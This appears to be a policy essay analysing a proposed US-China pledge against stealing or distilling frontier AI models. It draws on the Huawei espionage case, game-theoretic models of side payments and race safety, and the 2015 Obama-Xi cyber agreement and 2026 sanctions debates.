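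Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, points out in *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage* (2015) that Clapper's wording still lets agencies steal a foreign firm's trade secrets, as long as they don't do it for an American firm or give one the results. They could even give an American firm the results for some purpose other than profit. In *The U.S. Corporate Theft Principle* (2014), Goldsmith repeats an example that officials gave the New York Times, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) can't spy on Airbus for Boeing but can spy on European trade negotiators to help American ones.

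Goldsmith thinks the United States drew the line there because it suits American interests. He quotes James Woolsey, a former CIA director, who said in 2000 that American companies mostly have no need to steal foreign technology. But they own much that others would like to steal. A country in that position, with very capable spies, would naturally want to forbid theft for the benefit of companies and permit most other spying. Goldsmith does not object to his country seeking such a rule, but in 2014 he had not heard a defence of it that would convince foreigners. Chinese officials similarly complained that Washington had defined legal spying to protect its own companies.

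Until 2015, China argued that strengthening the economy was ultimately a matter of national security, according to The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1*. That year it nevertheless accepted a version of the rule for hacking. The 2015 agreement restricts only who may benefit from the secrets, according to The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements*. Either government can still collect them for its own use.

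A rule based on purpose works badly for AI, because the same model can be both a commercial product and a hacking tool. An agency that copied a Chinese lab's weights could truthfully say it wanted them for national security. A no-theft pledge would forbid the copying, whatever the reason.

The United States would still give up little technology by making such a pledge. Private companies build America's frontier models, so the government could make little use of a stolen training method unless it gave the method to one of them. Its own rule forbids that if the aim is commercial advantage. The government could run stolen weights itself, but most Chinese weights are already public, and few Chinese models are better than what American agencies can get at home.

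### The Huawei operation

The NSA's operation against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, shows what the American rule permits. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. The NSA began targeting the company in early 2009 and obtained its client lists, its email archive and the source code of some products, according to *Report says NSA targeted Chinese tech giant Huawei* (2014), an Associated Press story. The agency could read the emails of Huawei's president, Ren Zhengfei.

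The operation, code-named Shotgiant, had two main aims, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Latest Leak* (Memmott, 2014). The NSA wanted to find any links between Huawei and the Chinese army. It also wanted to understand Huawei's equipment well enough to break into the networks of other countries that bought it, for surveillance and, if the president ordered it, for cyberattacks.

The NSA responded to the reports by restating the rule Clapper had given. The operation seems to have complied with that rule, since the reports gave no sign that Huawei's source code had reached an American competitor. But Goldsmith, quoted in Schneier (2014), *NSA Hacks Huawei*, called the American distinction "self-serving hairsplitting".

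If Huawei had been an AI lab, the same operation would have broken a no-theft pledge that covered developers' secrets. So by signing such a pledge, the United States would give up a kind of spying it has practised and defended.

The NSA wanted Huawei's code so that it could attack the people who used Huawei's products, and it might want a Chinese model's weights for a similar reason. If a foreign army relied on the model, the agency could search its own copy for inputs that made the model fail. The agency can download open-weight models, but Anthropic reports that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models proprietary. If they continue, a pledge will require the United States to give up more than it would now.

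### Why the leader would still want to watch

Even a leader that had no use for a rival's models would want to know how good they were. If American developers believe China is two months behind when it is really eight, they may cut short safety work they had time to finish. If they overestimate their lead, a Chinese breakthrough could surprise them.

The atomic bomb project is an example of the first mistake. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission searched the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and learned that Germany was far from building one. By then the American project was almost finished.

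Public testing can't fully replace spying on AI labs, because it doesn't cover the models that labs haven't released. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to spy on the executives, research leaders and computer systems of Chinese labs, as well as on Chinese regulators and chip companies. The agencies would look for signs of imminent danger, violations of export controls, and broken commitments on managing AI risk. In the same report, IFP recommends better protection for American models, and it sees no contradiction in doing both.

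A pledge could allow a government to read a lab's emails but not to copy its models, though that distinction would be hard to enforce. In the Huawei operation, the NSA took both emails and source code. A lab that found a foreign agency in its network might not be able to tell whether the agency was after emails or models, and would probably report a violation in either case.

### Four versions of the pledge

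The balance of sacrifices changes with what the pledge forbids.

| What the pledge forbids | What the leading power gives up | What the trailing power gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by governments | Very little while most Chinese weights are public | Copies of the best American models, including unreleased ones |
| Theft of weights and algorithmic secrets by governments and companies | A few useful Chinese methods, and some freedom to leave its companies alone | American models and training methods, and the freedom to ignore theft by its companies |
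| All such theft, and distillation | Little more, since its companies mostly have weaker models to copy | Also the training data its companies get from American models |
| All such theft, distillation, and all intelligence collection on AI developers | Also early warning, evidence of chip smuggling, and a way to check China's promises | Also advance knowledge of what American labs are building |

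A ban on governments stealing weights would be the easiest pledge to write but also the easiest to evade, because Beijing could leave the theft to a company and deny any part in it. The ban would also leave both sides free to steal algorithmic secrets.

Extending the ban to companies would close that loophole, but it would also make each government responsible for firms it may not fully control. This would change little in the United States, where stealing trade secrets is already a crime. China, however, would have to investigate its own national champions based on American accusations.

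Adding distillation to the pledge would address most of Washington's current complaints. Because China denies the distillation charges, it could say it was giving up nothing by accepting a ban, but it would then have to stop its companies from collecting AI models' answers through foreign accounts or explain why it hadn't. The drafters would also have to exempt distillation that a model's developer permits, or the ban could prohibit companies from training on the outputs of open models whose owners allow it.

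A ban on all intelligence collection would hurt the United States most. It would lose its warning of Chinese progress and its best way to check whether China was keeping the rest of the pledge. China would lose information too, but it could still learn roughly where the frontier was from the products American companies sell.

The United States would therefore probably want the pledge to cover distillation but not intelligence collection. China might prefer the narrow ban on stealing weights, or it might answer an American proposal with the broadest version, which sounds even-handed but would be very hard for Washington to accept. During the earlier dispute, Goldsmith (2013) argued in *Why the USG Complaints Against Chinese Economic Cyber-Snooping Are So Weak* that progress required Americans to consider which of their own cyber operations they would reduce in return for concessions.

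### Does theft prevent a dangerous monopoly?

Some spies have defended theft as a way to keep the peace. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. In the 1990s, he said he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons would be dangerous.

The same argument applies to AI if one country could get far enough ahead to dictate terms to the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against an American race to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), discusses the possibility that rivals would attack such a project or steal its research to keep pace. A pledge that stopped theft might therefore make an attack more tempting.

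Chinese officials could find support for this fear in Anthropic's paper. In the future Anthropic hopes for, the American lead keeps growing and gives Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing. That prospect gives the United States a good reason to want a pledge and China an equally good reason to refuse it.

But theft puts dangerous models in more hands. A thief with the weights can strip out the developer's safeguards, and may guard its copy so poorly that criminals steal it too. Theft also takes away months that a careful leader could have spent on safety. American companies have kept racing even though they say Chinese firms copy them on an industrial scale, so they have shown no sign that expecting theft makes a leader less eager to race.

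The atomic precedent doesn't settle the matter. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not use them against the Soviet Union. Theft probably shortened that monopoly by a few years at most, and nobody can know what a longer one would have led to.

China is only four to eight months behind, so there is not yet much of a monopoly to prevent, and the dangers of spreading stolen models seem to matter more. That could change if AI systems did most AI research and a lead of a few months grew until no rival could catch up. The leader would then have the most to gain from a pledge, and the trailing power would have the strongest reason to steal.

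## When does an exchange of promises fail, and when can a side payment rescue it?

Two states will exchange promises not to steal only if each prefers a world where neither steals to one where both do. A small game shows how that condition can fail, and how much one state would have to pay the other to make it hold. The payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI. The only assumptions behind them are that the trailing state gains more from stealing than the leader does, and that the leader loses more from being stolen from.

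### A pledge the trailing state would refuse

In each period, say a few months, both states decide whether to steal. After subtracting the cost of spying, the trailing state gains 4 from stealing and the leader gains 0.5. The leader loses 6 when the trailing state steals from it, and the trailing state loses 1 when the leader steals from it.

| | Trailing state doesn't steal | Trailing state steals |
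|---|---|---|
| **Leader doesn't steal** | Leader 0, trailing state 0 | Leader −6, trailing state 4 |
| **Leader steals** | Leader 0.5, trailing state −1 | Leader −5.5, trailing state 3 |

Each state does better by stealing, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both steal. Only the leader is worse off than if neither had stolen, because the trailing state gets 3 from mutual theft and 0 from mutual restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player also does best by cheating, but both end up worse off than if neither had cheated.

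Even if inspections detected every theft immediately, the trailing state would still refuse to sign, because it would lose 3 per period under a pledge that both sides kept. Verification can save an agreement only when both sides want it.

### The price of a signature

If the leader makes a side payment of s in each period and enforcement is perfect, the trailing state accepts when s is at least 3, which is what it gives up under the deal, and the leader accepts when s is at most 5.5, which is what it loses from mutual theft. Any payment from 3 to 5.5 leaves neither worse off, and the amount they agree on depends on how well each could do without a deal.

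This assumes that the payment works like money, so the leader loses exactly what the trailing state gains. A payment worth more to the trailing state than to the leader would widen the range. But if the payment made the trailing state a stronger rival, the leader could lose far more than the trailing state gained.

The leader could also spend money on security instead of paying its rival. Suppose spending 1 per period on security halves both the trailing state's gain from theft and the leader's loss. Without a deal, the leader then gets −3.5 and the trailing state gets 1. If the leader has to maintain its security after a deal, both states would accept a payment from 1 to 2.5. Paying 1 for security and a little over 1 for the pledge costs the leader less than paying 3 for the pledge alone.

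Spending more on security doesn't always lower the price the leader must pay for a pledge, though. *Economic Espionage* (Grabiszewski and Minor, 2019) found that stronger counterespionage can reduce a country's own research and increase foreign theft.

### When the only penalty is the end of the deal

No court can make a great power keep such a bargain, so game theorists usually replace legal enforcement with a threat. If either side cheats, the payments stop and both sides steal in every later period.

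How well this threat works depends on how much the two states care about the future. The discount factor d is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. It is close to 1 for a patient state and lower for one that is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon.

A trailing state that keeps its promise receives s in every period, which is worth s/(1 − d) in total. If it takes the payment and steals anyway, it gets s + 4 once and 3 in each period after that. It therefore keeps its promise if

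s/(1 − d) ≥ s + 4 + 3d/(1 − d), which simplifies to s ≥ 4/d − 1.

The leader can cheat as well, by withholding the payment and stealing in the same period. It would gain 0.5 once and then get −5.5 in each later period. It keeps its promise if

−s/(1 − d) ≥ 0.5 − 5.5d/(1 − d), which simplifies to s ≤ 6d − 0.5.

At d = 0.9, the payment has to be between about 3.44 and 4.9. This range is narrower than under perfect enforcement, because each side must now get enough from the deal to give up the one-period gain from cheating. The range shrinks as d falls, and below a d of about 0.78, no payment is both large enough for the trailing state and small enough for the leader.

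The timing of the payment also matters. If the leader pays at the end of each period, after checking that nothing was stolen, a trailing state that steals forfeits that period's payment. The trailing state's minimum then falls to 4 − d, or 3.1 at d = 0.9, while the leader's maximum stays at 4.9. This works only if the leader can discover a theft before the payment is due.

### Payments that unravel

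The game so far assumes that the same payoffs repeat forever, but a pledge that worked would presumably change them by widening the capability gap. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a bargain between rivals whose capability gap can change. A leader and a laggard race toward a breakthrough, and neither knows how far off it is. Research costs money, produces discoveries at random, and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

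Stafford and Trager also considered a deal in which the leader pays in money and keeps its discoveries. In some cases this deal never starts. The leader pulls further ahead while the laggard stays out of the race, so the laggard's threat to rejoin weakens until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will rejoin while it still can. A leader that foresees the laggard's return will stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning repeats back to the first period. The cases in which sharing technology works and paying money doesn't are those where small discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away.

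A no-theft pledge seems less exposed to this problem. The trailing state continues its own research and can still threaten to resume stealing. A wider gap does not remove that threat, at least until the trailing state is too far behind to use what it steals. Better security could remove it, however. If both governments expected American labs to be impossible to steal from after a certain date, the leader would have no reason to pay from then on, and the earlier payments could unravel in the same way. Uncertainty about the date would help the deal survive.

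Stafford and Trager found that the size of the gap between leader and laggard can decide whether a deal is possible. In one example with high stakes, sharing works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard prefers to race. At three or more, the leader prefers to keep what it knows, because it will probably win anyway. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing the race from 4 to 1, the leader refused to share at every gap. A leader makes concessions only if it fears a loss, which is also why the most it would pay in the theft game rises with its loss from theft.

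The model's specific results don't carry over to a no-theft pledge, because nobody in the model can steal. The laggard can learn only from its own research or from the leader's gifts. Under the deal, it also gives up research altogether. That is a far bigger sacrifice than giving up theft, so a no-theft pledge should require a smaller side payment.

### Why theft has to destroy value

With perfect enforcement, the range of acceptable payments is exactly as wide as the value that mutual theft destroys. In the example, the two victims lose 7 in total and the two thieves gain 4.5, so theft destroys 2.5. Acceptable payments run from 3 to 5.5, a range that is also 2.5 wide.

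Suppose instead that theft only moves value from one state to the other. The leader loses 4 when the trailing state gains 4, and the trailing state loses 0.5 when the leader gains 0.5. Mutual theft then gives the leader −3.5 and the trailing state 3.5. Even with perfect enforcement, the only payment both would accept is 3.5, which leaves neither better off than mutual theft. In the repeated game, the trailing state needs at least 4/d − 0.5 and the leader will pay at most 4d − 0.5. At d = 0.9, the trailing state needs 3.94 but the leader will pay only 3.1, and the minimum exceeds the maximum at every d below 1.

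So the leader's loss has to be larger than the trailing state's gain. If d is 0.9 and the other numbers are unchanged, the leader must lose at least 4.4 from a theft that gives the trailing state 4. The question is whether AI theft hurts the leader that much more than it helps the trailing state.

A mutual promise not to steal may not leave both sides better off, because the victim of a theft keeps the original and so theft can add to what the world has. Whitney and Gaisford's *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage* (1999) concluded that when two producing countries spy on each other, both may gain because technology passes between them, and that economic espionage is generally good for consumers. Stupak's *Industrial cyberespionage in research and development races* modelled companies that hack each other while competing to develop a product. It found that hacking could raise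 or lower their investment and profits, and that in some circumstances the final product was better.

If theft creates value overall, no deal is possible. If the leader in the original game lost only 3 from each theft, for example, it would pay at most 2.5, and the trailing state would still want 3.

Whitney and Gaisford's argument fits distillation fairly well, because cheap models trained partly on a rival's answers are useful to customers everywhere. It fits much less well when an intelligence service uses a stolen hacking model. Consumers gain nothing, and the victims of its hacking have to repair the damage and strengthen their defences, which may well cost them more than the service gains. A pledge that covers only dangerous weights may therefore be easier to agree on than a ban on distillation.

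The evidence from older industries mostly suggests that theft destroys value. Kao and Tadepalli found that worldwide exports fell by 10% in the sectors that spies had stolen from, which they take as a sign of a net loss and not just a shift of sales from America to China. But the victims lost the most revenue in industries that spend relatively little on research. One explanation they offer is that stolen technology in faster-moving industries would soon have been out of date anyway. AI moves very fast, so the loss from any one stolen model could be smaller than their averages suggest.

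Retaliation is a more certain source of waste. Sanctions usually hurt both the country that imposes them and their target, so a deal that ends them saves both sides money. Security spending is also a waste for the two states together, but a pledge would save little of it at first.

### Accident risk

The largest loss might come from accidents, which could hurt both states if theft makes a race closer and a close race makes developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this carelessness. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the safety level the team chose, and otherwise causes a disaster.

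When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level of

Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Here Δ is the top team's lead over the second team, and e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's win is as bad as a disaster). A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include theft in their model, but their formula can be used to estimate its effect. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If the second team steals enough to halve the lead, the leader's safety level drops to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. The leader's expected payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the thief's falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Because theft hurts the thief in this case, a trailing state would stop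 stealing without any payment if it believed the model.

The model is unlikely to persuade a real trailing state not to steal. It assumes that a better AI is worth nothing until someone wins, whereas a stolen AI can be useful for hacking immediately. It also has only one round, so nobody can promise, pay or retaliate. It is still useful for showing how theft might harm both sides in a way that neither has considered.

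Whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one depends on how hostile the two states are and how capable the laggard is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary paper, models two states that slowly learn how to use a risky technology. In each period, each state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the shared risk is lower while one state is clearly behind. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners because it has no other way to win, and the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

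China in 2026 could well be the capable laggard. If the result applied to theft, stealing enough to draw level would make a disaster less likely, and a pledge not to steal would destroy value. But the result is hard to apply to theft, because in the model a state learns only through its own progress, and what it learns makes the technology both more powerful and safer. Someone who copies an AI model's weights gets the power without the developer's understanding of its faults, so stolen capability is probably more dangerous than the same capability reached by research.

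Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk, because rivals become willing to deploy more powerful versions of it. A leader that shared safety methods in exchange for a pledge not to steal its AI therefore couldn't be sure that its rival would become safer.

The two models of accident risk give different predictions about what happens when a laggard catches up, and judging which is more accurate requires knowing how hostile the two states are and how much each would risk to win. Accident risk may be the best reason to think a deal is possible, but negotiators could not put a monetary value on it.

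### When the two states are level

Suppose now that the two states are equally capable, and that each gains 2 by stealing and loses 3 if the other steals from it. If both steal, each gets −1. If neither steals, each gets 0. If only one steals, it gets 2 and its victim gets −3.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each still does better by stealing, whatever the other does, but now both prefer mutual restraint to mutual theft. Neither has to pay the other. They need only a reason to keep their promises, and the threat of a breakdown can provide one. A state that cheats gets 2 once and −1 in every later period, so both keep the pledge if

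0 ≥ 2 − d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 2/3.

The example assumes that equal states would still want to steal from each other, which seems reasonable. According to American University's *Blocking exports and raising tariffs is a bad defense against cyber espionage* (2025), countries with similar advanced industries are the most likely to hack each other because they compete in the same markets.

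Even between equals, the threat of a breakdown won't prevent theft if the competition is likely to end soon. Suppose a state values the next period 0.97 times as much as the current one, but in each period there is some chance that one side makes a breakthrough that ends the competition. If that chance is 10%, d is 0.97 × 0.9, or about 0.87. The pledge between equals fails once the chance of a breakthrough exceeds about 31% per period, and the paid deal between unequal states fails at about 20%. These figures leave out the value of the breakthrough itself. If a theft could decide who made it, states would be more tempted to steal, and both deals would fail at a lower chance of a breakthrough.

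Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found something similar about safety. In their model, developers can take precautions or skip them. Skipping them is faster but risks losing everything the developer has won. When the final prize is close and very large, taking precautions until the other side skips them does no more for safety than always taking them, because the reckless developer may have won by the time the careful one retaliates.

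A race of this kind is a dilemma only when the probability of disaster falls in a middle range. If skipping precautions makes a developer v times as fast, taking them is better for the group when that probability is above 1 − 1/v. But developers who copy whatever succeeds will take precautions only when it is above 1 − 1/(3v). If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, those limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers need a rule to make them do what is best for the group. Above 78% they take precautions without one, and below 33% a rule requiring precautions does more harm than good.

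In a later paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled careful developers who could punish reckless ones by slowing them down, or reward other careful ones by speeding them up, losing some speed themselves either way. When the prize was large enough and punishers could halt their rivals completely, even by halting themselves, careful behaviour prevailed throughout the range where a rule was needed. In other conditions, punishment held back development that was worth the risk. Rewards avoided that problem and in several scenarios made development both safer and faster.

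That is mildly encouraging for side payments, but the developers in these models all start out equal and learn by imitation. None is ahead, and none can hold out for a larger payment. The models are therefore more useful for understanding how habits spread through an industry than for estimating what Washington would have to offer Beijing.

### Slow detection

So far a thief has enjoyed only one period of cheating before the deal broke down. Real victims can take much longer to notice. If discovery takes k periods, a cheater in the game between equals gets 2 in each of those periods, and restraint holds only if

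d ≥ (2/3)^(1/k).

In the game between unequal states, the smallest payment the trailing state would accept rises to 4/dᵏ − 1. The most the leader would pay does not change, because its most tempting way to cheat is to stop paying, and the trailing state would notice that immediately.

| Periods before the victim discovers a theft | Equal states: lowest d at which the pledge holds | Unequal states, d = 0.9: lowest payment the trailing state needs | Unequal states, d = 0.9: highest payment the leader will make |
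|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.44 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 3.94 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 4.49 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 5.10 | 4.9 |

If the leader takes four periods to discover a theft, no payment works in the unequal case. With three-month periods, the leader would have to discover thefts within about nine months for any deal to be possible. That figure applies only to this example, but in practice too, the trailing state can check whether it has been paid, while the leader may never learn that someone has copied its model.

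Stafford and Trager are more hopeful that a deal can survive hidden cheating. In their model, it can survive even if the leader cannot observe the laggard's research. Secret research costs the laggard money and may cause an accident that reveals it, so cheating often isn't worthwhile. Stealing a model costs less than developing one and does not itself cause an accident, so these deterrents are weaker against theft.

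A careful thief may also limit his thefts so that he is never caught. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) models a player with secret information, like the Allies after they broke Enigma. Each time he uses the information, his opponent becomes more suspicious, and she leaves for good once her suspicion passes a limit. If she tolerates a success rate of up to one in four, a player who values the future enough (a discount factor above about 0.82) never exceeds her limit and keeps using the information about one time in four indefinitely.

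Patience makes states keep their promises in the basic game, but when detection depends on how often they cheat, it also leads them to cheat sparingly. The opponent in Wang's model never hunts for spies or considers whether the pattern of successes looks deliberate, while a real counterintelligence service would do both.

Inspecting labs more closely would help detect theft sooner, but it could also show each side how close the other is in capability. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger in their model of an AI race is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because a team that sees a close rival takes fewer precautions. An inspector could avoid this problem by confirming that a lab holds no stolen weights without reporting how good the lab's own models are.

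A pledge that both sides sometimes broke could still be better than none. If two equal states each steal in one period out of four, each averages −0.25 per period, compared with −1 if both always steal. A state that kept its word while the other stole one period in four would average −0.75. It might reasonably tolerate those thefts, and it would be worse off under a rule that ended the deal at the first proven theft.

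## Can pressure bring a trailing state to sign?

A leader that doesn't want to pay the trailing state to sign a pledge can try to pressure it with sanctions instead. In the game between unequal states, the trailing state gets 3 per period from mutual theft and 0 from a pledge that both sides keep. If sanctions reduced its payoff by more than 3 in every period without a pledge, it would sign without being paid.

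In September 2015, China agreed to stop hacking American companies for the benefit of its own. This is the closest precedent for a no-theft pledge because China gave up more than the United States did.

### The promise of September 2015

Presidents Obama and Xi announced the promise at the White House on 25 September. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, according to the White House transcript, *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Obama added that the United States didn't do this anyway. The promise therefore required no change by US agencies, and The Daily Beast's *Obama Stares Down China on Cyberspying* (2015) noted that the deal had always been about getting China to stop.

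China got no obvious concession on other issues in return. Xi asked at the same news conference for looser American export controls on civilian technology, but the terms on hacking did not include this. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) lists the other main terms, under which the two governments would answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, promote rules for states' behaviour online and hold high-level talks. The agreement was not legally binding, as the legal website Lawfare points out.

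### Why China agreed

The threat of sanctions is the most common explanation. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the property of hackers who stole trade secrets for profit. By August the press reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies, and nine days before the summit Obama said publicly that he was ready to act. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief, Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate because sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit. Samm Sacks, then a China analyst at the Eurasia Group, told The Daily Beast that only the prospect of imminent sanctions had made the deal possible.

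The timing is good evidence that the threat produced the announcement, but weaker evidence that the threat reduced the hacking, because the hacking had begun to fall more than a year earlier.

That earlier date fits better with the indictments of May 2014, when the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking six American organisations. Nobody expected the officers to stand trial, but the American security company FireEye judged in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that Beijing probably took the charges much more seriously than American sceptics did. Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* repeats a less encouraging account that unnamed US officials gave the Washington Post. They thought the indictments had moved much of the hacking from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

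Xi also had his own reasons to control the army's hackers. From 2012 he cracked down on officials and soldiers who used state resources for private ends, and at the end of 2015 he put the army's cyber units under a new central command. If he was going to stop freelance hacking anyway, he gave up little by making the promise and got a successful summit in return.

Segal and Laskai think Beijing may never have meant to keep the promise, and may have planned to continue commercial spying without getting caught. The Chinese army, which did most of the hacking, was not represented in the new talks. The wording also had loopholes. Herb Lin of Stanford University noted that a ban on "knowingly" supporting theft doesn't stop a government from ignoring it, and Sacks thought China might not count important state-owned firms as companies.

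These explanations are compatible. The threat of sanctions probably determined what Xi promised and when, while his army reforms made the promise easier to keep. This makes the case a weaker precedent for AI, because in 2015 the United States was pressing China to give up something Xi may already have wanted to reduce, whereas China's incentives to steal AI models are growing.

### How much the hacking fell

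FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were working from China or for the Chinese state. It identified 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The number of break-ins active in a given month fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, according to Segal and Laskai. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% over two years.

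Much of that decline came before the promise. The numbers were already falling when FireEye saw a further dip just before Xi's visit. It thought Beijing might have arranged that dip to avoid embarrassment. After the promise, 13 groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, for example, three groups got into the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them, although FireEye did not see the groups take any data.

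Some of the continued hacking may not have broken the promise. One group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Such software has both military and commercial uses, and FireEye acknowledged that it often couldn't tell which purpose a theft served without knowing who used the data.

FireEye could see only the break-ins that its customers and products revealed, so hackers who got better at hiding would look the same in its figures as hackers who had stopped. The number of break-ins is also a poor measure of loss. East German evaluators rated fewer than 3% of their stolen items very valuable. A Chinese service that made a tenth as many break-ins but chose its targets well could have kept most of the benefit.

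Some evidence suggests that Chinese hackers became harder to detect. FireEye itself described the remaining activity as more focused and calculated. Recorded Future (2023), another security company, reported that Chinese state hackers had become stealthier, such as by routing attacks through anonymising networks, and that military reorganisation and public exposure were likely causes. But that report describes hacking years after the promise, so it can't show how much of the fall before 2016 was real.

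Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, provided better evidence of a real fall because he could draw on more than one company's customers. In November 2018, according to Reuters, he accused China of violating the agreement but also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since it was made. He was making a case against China, so he had little reason to exaggerate its good behaviour. A 2018 US counterintelligence report also implied that the agreement had limited the kind of spying it covered, according to The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* The hacking probably did fall, though by less than 90% if some of it went unseen, and the agreement was only part of the reason.

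### Why the effect wore off

According to Bloomberg, Joyce said the hacking had picked up again over the previous year, so the promise held for about two years. Geller reported in Politico that as trade tensions grew, the hacking returned to its earlier pace and spread to new areas, such as technology with both civilian and military uses.

Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing no longer had much to gain from keeping its promise. By 2018 the Trump administration had imposed tariffs, restricted Chinese investment and blocked Chinese telecommunications companies. It demanded an end to state-sponsored hacking of companies before it would ease the trade war, but hacking was only one of its complaints, so Beijing may have doubted that keeping the promise would bring much relief. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, offers two other possible explanations. Xi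 may have seen the promise as a personal one to Obama that ended when Obama left office. Or China may have decided that stealing technology with military uses was a matter of national security and so was still allowed. That position became easier to defend once American officials began to describe economic security as national security.

The tariffs point to a general limit on threats. Sanctions deter theft only to the extent that a state can avoid them by not stealing. Let F be what sanctions would cost the trailing state, q the chance that it faces them if it steals, and r the chance that it faces them if it doesn't. In the earlier game, stealing gains the trailing state 4 per period, so sanctions deter it when

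(q − r) × F ≥ 4.

Suppose the penalty F is 10, the leader catches and punishes half of all thefts, and it never punishes an innocent state. The expected penalty for theft is 5, and the trailing state does not steal. Then suppose there is also a 30% chance of the same sanctions for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute. Stealing now raises the chance of sanctions only from 30% to 65%, so it adds only 3.5 to the expected penalty. The trailing state steals, even though the leader is just as likely to catch it and just as willing to punish it.

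### The measures of 2026

The American campaign against distillation formally began on 23 April 2026, when the White House issued a memorandum signed by Kratsios, its science director. The administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them develop defences and "explore" ways to hold the culprits accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent a formal message to Beijing.

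A day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The act, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes it, would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies that had extracted capabilities from American models and those that had supplied them with fake accounts. The executive branch would publish a list of attackers, and a committee of officials would then vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to foreign organisations. The president could also choose to freeze the attackers' property.

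Just Security defends that discretion. A president who can withhold sanctions can offer to do so if a Chinese lab closes its fake accounts and makes verifiable commitments. Automatic sanctions would remove that bargaining power. In the formula, discretion helps the leader keep r low.

Critics of the US bill against AI model theft worry that it could sanction the wrong companies. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes objections that the bill relies too heavily on violations of terms of service, which are private contracts that AI companies can change whenever they like. The list of attackers might also rest on the companies' own accusations. The proposed remedy is to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence in each case. These changes would be fairer and should also deter better, because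 a lab that expects to be listed whatever it does has no reason to stop.

The pressure became more specific in July, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3. The Commerce Department was already investigating whether companies like Moonshot had illegal access to American chips. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that a White House official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

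### Would sanctions wreck the safety talks?

Paul Triolo, the analyst who had proposed putting model theft on the agenda of the US-China AI talks, told Reuters in July that Chinese retaliation for US sanctions could end both the talks and the meeting that Trump and Xi had planned for 24 September. The risk depended, he said, on how many companies Washington punished and how harshly. Beijing was already considering whether to restrict foreigners' access to Chinese models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September Beijing threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain those models.

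Losing access to Chinese models would hurt American businesses. These models handled about 60% of the text that US companies processed through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, opposed the campaign, saying that the leading American labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition and that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop."

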